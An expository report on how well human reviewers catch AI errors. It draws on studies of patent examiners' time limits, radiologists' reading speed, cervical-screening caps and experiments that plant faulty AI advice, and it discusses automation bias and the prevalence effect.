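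Paying reviewers for accuracy does not always make them more accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters received a bonus for correct judgments. The bonus did not raise their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, or make them less likely to accept wrong AI judgments, though it appeared to help on harder examples. Earlier research found that higher pay reduced this over-reliance. Stronger incentives will achieve little if people miss errors because they cannot recognise them.

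Rare catastrophes can make checking worthwhile even when typical errors do not justify it. Suppose that the AI errs in 0.2% of cases, and that 99 out of 100 errors cost $10,000 and the other costs $2 million. The average loss per error is then $29,900, and a check is worth about $42, well above its cost of $25. A firm that considers only typical errors would stop checking too early. So would a firm that could not pay for a catastrophe, because bankruptcy limits the share of the loss it bears.

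Errors also tend to cluster, which is the best argument against checking every case equally. Suppose a system makes an average of two errors per 1,000 cases, each costing $10,000, and 1.5 of those errors occur in 50 recognisable cases, such as patients with unusual combinations of diseases. If a check costs $25 and catches 70% of errors, checking all 1,000 cases costs $25,000 and prevents $14,000 of losses, while checking only the 50 costs $1,250 and prevents $10,500. Requiring the same check everywhere wastes most of the reviewers' time and, unless the firm hires more reviewers, leaves less time for the cases that need it.

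This approach works only if someone can identify the risky cases in advance. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on AI for harder tasks, even when the AI is less accurate on them, and that people check less carefully when tasks are complex or time is short. Reviewers who choose which cases to check may therefore choose the wrong ones. A firm also needs to check some cases that seem safe, or it will not notice when errors start to appear among them.

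If a reviewer checks the system's work with a second AI built on the same underlying model, the second AI may miss the first one's errors, and *q* will be lower than tests on ordinary errors suggest. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, includes such shared errors in a model of liability for AI-assisted work. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also assumes that people's ability to oversee a system decays when the system works well. In that case *q* falls along with *p*, and reviewers may not recover their old catch rate when the system suddenly gets worse.

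### Predictions for the evidence

If these models are right, even committed reviewers should catch a smaller share of the AI's errors when they have less time per case. Extra time should help less when reviewers have a quota, face trouble for overriding the AI, or never learn of their mistakes.

Reviewers should also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. An experiment in which one AI output in four is wrong may therefore make people look more vigilant than they are in a job where one output in 500 is wrong, at least if participants notice how often the system fails.

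Mistakes should be most common where they cost the decider least. An insurer pays for a treatment that it wrongly approves, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal. A bank loses money on a bad loan but usually doesn't learn that an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Unless appeals, regulators or courts change these costs, both have more reason to check approvals than refusals.

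A rational lack of effort is often hard to distinguish from automation bias, since both lead people to accept wrong outputs quickly. In an experiment that Lijo discusses, consultants who used AI for a task it handled badly finished faster than consultants without AI and were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much or decided that an experimental task did not deserve more effort. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's true error rate. If reviewers still miss most errors when they have enough time, good information and strong reasons to check, weak incentives do not explain the missed errors.

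## Studies of how time per case changes decisions

If the models are right, reviewers with less time per case should catch fewer errors. The better way to test this is to look at what happens when someone else changes the time a reviewer has. Comparing fast reviewers with slow ones is a poor test, because hard cases take longer and skilled people often work faster. Most evidence from such changes in time comes from work without AI, in which a trained person examines a file and decides whether to approve it.

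### Promotions at the US Patent Office

Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and reject claims that are not new or that would have been obvious to a specialist. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner has to grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it. Examiners spend 19 hours on an application on average, including several rounds of correspondence.

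The Patent Office allows examiners fewer hours per application as they rise through the federal pay grades. A GS-7 examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and a GS-14 examiner gets 23.4. For compound tools, a simple field, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used the cuts in review time that come with promotion to study how time affects examiners' decisions. They followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million applications and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not receive better inventions.

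The table shows the estimated change in an examiner's work between GS-7 and GS-14, in percentage points.

| Measure | Average | Change | Change after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Prior-art citations that came from the examiner | 55% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| Obviousness as a share of rejections | 45% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| US patents that the European and Japanese offices also granted | 44% | – | −7.0 |

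Examiners with less time searched less and granted more patents. They also made relatively fewer obviousness rejections, which take the longest because the examiner has to combine several documents into an argument. The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application, so their decisions give a rough check on quality. The last row suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, although it cannot show that any particular patent was invalid.

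Promotion changes more than the hours an examiner gets per application, so Frakes and Wasserman test several other explanations for the higher grant rates. Grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually drift down while the examiner stays in the same grade, whereas they would keep rising between promotions if experience made examiners lenient. Higher pay does not explain the jumps either, because examiners also get raises within a grade that do not change their hours. Promoted examiners also did not receive noticeably different applications, judging by the size of the applicants and whether they had already filed in Europe and Japan.

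Weaker supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in grant rates after promotion. Examiners near the top of the scale gain the power to sign some or all decisions alone, so they may take less care. But grant rates also rise at earlier promotions that bring no new signing power, and the most time-consuming rejections decline most. Supervisors could still informally check an examiner's work less closely after each promotion.

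Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied the patent office's 2010 decision to give every examiner two more hours per application, a change unrelated to promotion. The quality of "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as dosage rather than the active ingredient, then improved according to the European measure. The office also changed how it credited examiners' work that year, so the extra hours may not explain all of the improvement.

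The same study found that after each promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary drug patents that the European office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. The share did not fall for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to search for. The decline was also larger when the examiner could not have seen a European search report. Lack of time explains this pattern better than a general loss of care.

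### Rushed examiners choose the cheaper decision

Less time can also lead to fewer approvals. Patent examiners have a production quota every two weeks, and many used to finish a large share of their first reviews on the last day. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, report that examiners were much less likely to allow these last-minute applications. Examiners can meet the quota with a hasty rejection and correct it in the next round, but a patent is final once granted.

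Examiners who are short of time overall therefore grant more patents, while those facing a deadline reject more applications in the first round. Both groups choose the decision that takes the least effort at the time. For someone reviewing an AI output, the easiest decision is usually to accept it, whether the system proposes a payment or a refusal. Cigna's monthly scorecards for the doctors who review insurance claims and the quotas for content moderators can therefore have opposite effects on the public, depending on what the software recommends.

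In 2011 the Patent Office added bonuses based on how many days examiners took to complete their work. The share of first reviews finished on the last day of the quota period fell by about half, and the rushed rejections almost disappeared. Applications moved faster, and a comparison with European decisions showed no loss of accuracy. The bonuses rewarded examiners for starting sooner without cutting the hours allowed for each application, so an employer can sometimes reduce delay without making each review shorter.

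### Whether more time would pay for itself

In *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the office was right not to examine applications more thoroughly, because few patents matter commercially and it is cheaper to let courts scrutinise those few. Lemley had to guess how much decisions would improve with extra time. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman replaced his guesses with estimates and reached the opposite conclusion.

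Their estimates for doubling examination time are, in millions of dollars a year:

| Effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of examiners | −660 |
| Less litigation | +491 |
| Fewer challenges before the Patent Office's appeal board | +112 |
| Lower legal fees for applicants | +301 |
| Net saving | +244 |

Without the expected savings on applicants' legal fees, the reform would lose $57 million a year. Frakes and Wasserman expect these savings because examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer rounds of correspondence per application. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, questions whether this would happen and whether the office could hire enough examiners of the same quality. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) quotes a critic who thinks no affordable examination could protect patents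 from a system of challenges that ignores their presumed validity.

The calculation also omits the harm that invalid patents do to consumers and competitors. Including it would probably strengthen the case for more time. In their study of drug patents, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary applications would bring generic drugs to market 16.9 years sooner in total across all the drugs affected. Consumers would gain far more than the extra examiners cost, but lower expected profits might discourage companies from developing new drugs.

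Most of these savings would go to companies and patients, while the Patent Office would pay the cost from its budget. The office is also accountable for its backlog, which stood at 838,000 applications in January 2025, according to *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

In October 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) raised the output it expects for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100% of an examiner's quota. It also told supervisors to conduct at least four in-depth quality reviews of each examiner every quarter instead of two, and to check senior examiners' first decisions before they go out, according to its *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners still expected quality to slip. In November 2026 GAO warned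 that the effort to cut the backlog puts quality and examiner retention at risk. According to USPTO, its director has defended speed by saying that examining an application one week sooner raises the value of an American company by about $35,000 on average.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

In 2015 the radiologist Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues published a small experiment on reading speed. They measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to read CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. The radiologists made 6 major misses in 60 readings (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

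With so few readings, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Even that range assumes the 60 readings were independent, although they came from only five radiologists. The radiologists also knew they were reading unusually fast, and a person who works quickly every day may adapt. In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), an interview about the experiment, Sokolovskaya calls for a larger study at several hospitals. The radiologists Muroff and Berlin warn against applying the results of such small studies to the whole profession, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*.

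Larger studies use hospital records, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, analysed 2.9 million examinations and linked errors to longer and busier shifts. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined bowel scans read by seven radiologists at two centres. The radiologists found fewer polyps as they read more scans in a day, and slower readers found more polyps. The pattern was similar at both centres despite their different workflows, but some radiologists may have read urgent scans first.

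In neuroradiology, errors were more common on busier shifts, but the scans with errors had also taken longer to read. Busy shifts probably make errors more common, and difficult scans probably take longer and produce more mistakes. Yee, in *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*, instead describes the errors as causing the busy shifts, which makes little sense. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital concluded that speed mattered less than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020).

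A very large randomised trial in English breast screening also suggests that long sessions need not reduce accuracy. Two people there read each batch of mammograms, usually in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had the second reader go through some batches in reverse order, which made no difference to how many cancers the readers found. The trial tested fatigue within a batch and did not vary the time per image, so it does not contradict Sokolovskaya's result.

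### The daily limit on cervical smears

Screeners of cervical smears look through a microscope for a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands of normal ones. They pass suspicious slides to a pathologist but can usually clear a normal one themselves. If a screener clears an abnormal slide by mistake, nobody may notice until the woman develops cancer years later. People who review AI decisions face a similar problem when errors are rare and approving one leaves no trace.

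In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that some American laboratories had screeners examine far more slides than experts considered safe. Some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, which rewarded them for looking less carefully. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required the government to limit how many slides a person may examine in a day.

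The regulations limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. At the full limit, this allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide over an eight-hour day. The limit applies to a screener's total across all laboratories. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener based on their accuracy and reassess it every six months, and laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners clear. Because these measures were introduced together, it is impossible to tell from the history how much the cap alone reduced errors.

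The regulation prohibits laboratories from using 100 slides as an individual's performance target, but they could still be tempted to do so because faster screening lowers the cost per slide. At a hypothetical $320 a day, a screener who examines 60 slides costs the laboratory $5.33 per slide, while one who examines 100 costs $3.20. If a competitor bases its prices on 100 slides, a laboratory whose screeners examine 60 has to explain to its customers why it charges more. Its managers can also point out that 100 is legal, even though the government set that number as a maximum and not as a safe pace for everyone.

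Machines that pre-screen slides made the limit harder to apply. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which American regulators approved in 2003, selects 22 areas of a slide for the screener to examine. If those areas look normal, the screener can clear the slide without looking at the rest. Manufacturers argued that screeners could therefore handle up to about 200 slides a day. Laboratories disagreed about how to count a slide that needed both a partial and a full examination.

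In 2010 federal agencies told laboratories to count a partial examination as half a slide, a full one as one slide, and both together as one and a half. A screener who never needs a full examination can screen 200 slides in eight hours, at 2.4 minutes each. If one slide in five needs both, the maximum is about 142. This gives screeners an incentive to avoid full examinations, because a slide that gets both uses three times as much of the daily allowance as one that gets only a partial examination.

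Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that screeners using the ThinPrep system became significantly less accurate when they examined more than 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories using such machines average no more than 70 slides a day per screener. It also objected to estimating a safe daily workload from shorter periods of screening, because a person may not be able to keep up the same pace all day. Companies that use AI to shorten reviews also have to judge how much human time it replaces.

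### Disability judges and the cost of delay

Slow decisions can also do serious harm. People refused disability benefits by the US Social Security Administration can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In 2008 the average wait for a decision was more than 500 days, and some applicants died or lost their homes while they waited.

In 2007 the agency asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that leaves about three to four hours per case, including the hearing and the reading of what may be hundreds of pages of medical records. The number of decisions rose from about 550,000 in 2007 to about 820,000 in 2012, and the average wait fell to roughly a year. The agency also hired many judges, so the target does not account for all of the improvement.

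The judges' union sued in 2013, arguing that the target pushed its members to approve claims. A refusal needs a longer explanation than an approval and often leads to an appeal. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2015. It treated the suit as a dispute about working conditions, which belonged in civil service procedures, and did not decide whether the target made judgments worse.

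Nationally, the share of claims that judges approved fell from more than 60% to about half in the years after the agency introduced the target, although the union's argument might suggest a rise. This does not prove the union wrong, because the recession may have brought in weaker claims and the agency had begun to scrutinise judges who approved nearly every claim. Unlike the patent study, these figures do not compare the same judge on similar cases with different amounts of time.

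The harm from delay is better documented. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) compared disability applicants whose files happened to go to slower or faster staff for the initial decision. Those whose files went to slower staff were less likely to have a job years later, probably in part because they had stayed out of work while they waited. A reviewer who spends an extra hour on one file may therefore help that applicant but harm the next one in the queue.

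### Quotas and minimum times

Quotas help managers who cannot see how hard a reviewer is working, and they protect people who are waiting for a decision. A two-week quota also lets reviewers save time on easy cases and spend it on hard ones, as patent examiners may do. A fixed minimum time per case removes some of that freedom and can waste time on files that a competent reviewer can settle quickly.

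The patent studies are strong evidence that a tighter quota can change what experienced professionals decide, but they don't show how many minutes an insurance claim needs. Cutting review time may also do more damage when reviewers already have little of it. In the earlier example, in which a reviewer catches 70% of errors in ten minutes, halving the time from 40 minutes to 20 lowers the catch rate from 99% to 91%, while halving it from ten minutes to five lowers the rate from 70% to 45%.

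A minimum time prevents a reviewer from closing a case too soon, but the reviewer can leave the file open and do something else. Neither a minimum time nor a cap on caseloads strengthens a weak incentive to check.

Patent examiners seem to respond to incentives as well as to time per case. Before they can sign decisions alone, they go through a trial period in which the quality of their work affects their promotion. Patent Progress (2018) reports that the share of decisions that allowed a patent fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% during this period and then recovered. Routine quality reviews, which have little effect on an examiner's career, produced no such change. The recovery may partly reflect the reduced time per case that comes with promotion, and some of the extra rejections may have been wrong.

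## Experiments that plant errors in AI advice

Frakes and Wasserman showed that hurried examiners grant more patents, but nobody knows for certain which of those patents were invalid. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They typically alter some of an AI system's advice so that it is wrong, then have people judge a set of cases with that advice. They measure the catch rate directly by counting how many of the wrong outputs each person rejects.

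A low catch rate does not prove that the AI misled anyone, because people also make mistakes without help. The better experiments therefore compare people who got wrong advice with others who judged the same cases with right advice or none. Such an experiment can find a large drop in accuracy under wrong advice even if the AI does more good than harm. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 90% when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points, but they still do better with the AI than without it as long as it errs in fewer than 40% of cases.

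### Doctors with faulty drafts and diagnoses

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In roughly a quarter of cases, then, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in, so a clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these cases as careful.

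Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors were given access to the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

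Doctors offered unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors offered advice with errors planted in half the cases. This gap understates the effect of the errors because it includes the cases without them. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group was right in only about 62% of the altered ones. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the faulty advice. The model, GPT-4o, is now old, but its age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors.

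The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the baseline.

Experience seems to protect people from misleading AI advice, though experimental results differ on how much. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Each resident read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and recommended what to do next. Every case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and different residents saw each version.

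In an earlier experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments, and the Dratsch figures are those reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*

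| Readers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The advanced residents in Ankara almost ignored the wrong estimates, while wrong suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of very experienced radiologists in the older study. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this gap. The residents read a description of what the scan showed, so a misleading estimate contradicted the text. The radiologists had to interpret the image themselves and choose a category on a scale where neighbouring categories are easy to confuse. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row,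 whereas the residents saw a wrong estimate in about half their cases. The Ankara result is more reassuring but less certain, because it comes from only ten advanced residents, all from one programme.

Wrong advice did the most damage when it falsely reassured the junior residents. When the AI rated a cancerous case as low risk, the share of junior residents who recommended the right next step fell from 92% to 48%.

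### Which errors people notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 Americans online to check figures from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that was labelled as the AI's answer but written by the researchers, and marked the figure right or wrong. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about which emissions count, although the rule appeared at the bottom of every screen.

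These participants spent about 55 seconds on each answer, whether they got it right or wrong, so they were not accepting the hard errors without checking. They probably found the AI's figure in the table and stopped there, since a number that appears in the source looks correct. A reviewer of a loan refusal or a denied claim faces errors of this kind, in which every fact matches the file but the system misapplied a rule.

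A similar experiment used computer code, which can run without trouble and still do the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills an AI agent that wrote code for them. In some tasks the code failed automatic checks. In others it passed them but contained a "silent" defect. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while people who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

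People who missed an error usually felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen on which people check an agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. An employer may therefore learn nothing useful by asking reviewers whether they checked carefully, even if they answer sincerely.

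Large errors are easier to notice if the reviewer has something to compare them with. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos, then showed them an AI's scores, 26 of which contained planted errors. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones, so their review did distinguish between the two. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors on a five-point scale.

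Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found the opposite pattern in an experiment that they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. They had 292 students at a Swiss university estimate how well other people had done in a maths test, using short personal profiles and a recommendation. The students were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large, and when they did, they adjusted it by less. The video raters had already scored each video themselves, so a bad AI score clashed with their own, whereas the students had only the short profile and could hardly tell a large error from a small one.

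### Automation bias and its rivals

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them, or to act on the machine's wrong advice. Research on aircraft cockpits established both mistakes before modern AI existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of the bias with newer systems too, but says its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

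Automation bias is hard to distinguish from a lack of skill or a sensible saving of effort, but experiments can help by changing one condition at a time. Beck and colleagues varied the effort that an override takes. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one. The second group let more errors through, as the earlier section's model of override effort would predict. But it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). A little extra work to override can deter careless objections as well as justified ones.

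The same experiment offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no difference, much like the one for raters in *Human-AI Complementarity*. It was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so the result is weak evidence of how a salaried doctor would respond to the risk of losing a job. Participants' attitudes toward AI mattered more. Those who distrusted it caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more right answers.

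This result does not show that companies should hire sceptics, because four of the seven answers that counted towards it were wrong, and such a high error rate favours suspicious reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 15% of correct outputs, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four in seven outputs are wrong, the sceptic gets 76% of cases right and the colleague 73%. If only 2% are wrong, the sceptic gets 85% right and the colleague 89%.

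*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) varied the quality of the AI advising 181 professional recruiters who judged 44 job applications. Recruiters randomly assigned a better algorithm spent less time on each application, followed the advice more readily and were less accurate than those assigned a worse one. This fits the economic prediction that people try less when a machine is good. The result is harder to explain by a lack of skill because the assignment was random.

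In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues at Harvard Business School had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage health innovations. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's verdict, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI than those working alone, and the effect was largest when the AI advised rejection. Both groups with AI help made better choices than the people working alone. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not further improve their choices. The researchers planted no errors and judged quality by later expert assessments, so this is weaker evidence than the medical trials about how often reviewers catch errors.

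The freedom to override a machine may make people more comfortable with it. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, 66% of students preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate human adviser when they had to accept the recommendation unchanged. The share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust it, and they were more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. A legal right to override can therefore help a company get its system accepted even if reviewers use that right badly.

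### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search images of jumbled objects for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

People also miss rare items more often outside the laboratory. Players of a smartphone game who searched luggage for forbidden items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into an American clinic's normal workload over several months. Radiologists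 missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same images in a separate session where half of all the cases were cancers. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

When targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they call something suspicious. Some of the misses are slips, which people correct if they can change their last answer. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible. If the video raters in *EduPanel* kept their catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% with a system that errs in 2% of cases, among 1,000 outputs they would object to about 9 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones. They would soon learn that more than nine in ten of their objections were mistaken, and would start objecting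 less.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among pictures of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The students knew the proportion in advance and lost nothing by missing a cancerous cell, so calling a doubtful cell healthy was a reasonable way to be right most of the time. The same habit would be much harder to defend in a hospital, where a miss can lead to a death.

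A follow-up with 290 users of a medical labelling app varied how often cancerous cells appeared in test images, on which the app told users whether they had been right. The test images were mixed with unlabelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells in every group. When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, users missed 35% to 40% of those in the unlabelled images. When half of them did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The expectations people form from feedback can therefore change their error rates even if the work stays the same. Reviewers of AI decisions may form theirs from incomplete feedback, since they may never hear about the wrong refusals they approve.

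Adding a second or third reviewer does not necessarily help. If three people each independently miss an error 30% of the time and the majority decides, the group misses it 22% of the time. But if each misses it 51.1% of the time, the group misses it 51.6% of the time. In the cell experiment, when targets were rarest, larger groups missed more of them. Letting any single objection stop the case would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

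Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system improves. Suppose that a system errs in 100 cases out of 1,000 and a reviewer catches 80 of the errors. A new version errs in only 10 cases, and because errors are now rare, the reviewer catches 3. Fewer people receive a wrong decision, 7 instead of 20, but the firm now pays for more than 300 reviews for each error caught, up from about 12. Hardly anyone has tested the prevalence effect with reviewers of real AI output. Most of the evidence comes from people searching images, such as scans of suitcases, and a reviewer who reads an insurance file line by line may be less prone to stop early.

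Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after code that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The samples are tiny and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

### Good advice that people reject

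One of the emissions tables in *Bias in the Loop* contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from electricity. About four in five participants rejected it.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated a probability, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their estimate. They revised it in only about a fifth of cases. An apparently obvious mistake by the AI made little further difference once the researchers accounted for some people hardly ever revising their estimates.

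Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. Their median scores were 76% and 74% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed sound suggestions, but others may simply have asked the model poor questions, whereas the researchers wrote a careful prompt when they tested the model alone.

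The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. The AI read chest X-rays more accurately than most of the radiologists, yet access to its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. A faint shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident but worsened them when it was unsure. Given these mistakes, the researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them decide together.

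Whether a human improves on the AI depends largely on which is better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and both together. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, the combination did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, but 0.64 better than people without AI. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, and the people also seem to have known when to trust the AI. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

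The most encouraging medical result comes from a study that planted no errors. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle, with or without help from a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, such as a feature of a heart scan that the file did not mention. O'Sullivan and colleagues report in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* that the cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, and that their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE than without it. Many of the fabrications were mild, however, and a specialist can easily check a claimed feature against the scan report. The cardiologists also knew they were in a trial. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that experts simply defer to whatever a fluent model writes.

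AI can also catch errors that every expert in a group misses. In *EduPanel*, all 12 raters accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, but the AI detected the mistake.

### From the experiment to the job

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most systems a company would be willing to use. The table shows how often the AI was wrong in the experiments where the mix of correct and incorrect outputs is known.

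| Experiment | Task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, group with errors | Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 |
| Atman and colleagues | Choosing the next step in breast imaging | About half |
| Beck and colleagues, final seven tables | Checking emissions figures | 4 of 7 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Accepting code | 4 of 6, half of them silent |
| Dratsch and colleagues, after the first ten | Rating mammograms | 12 of 40 |

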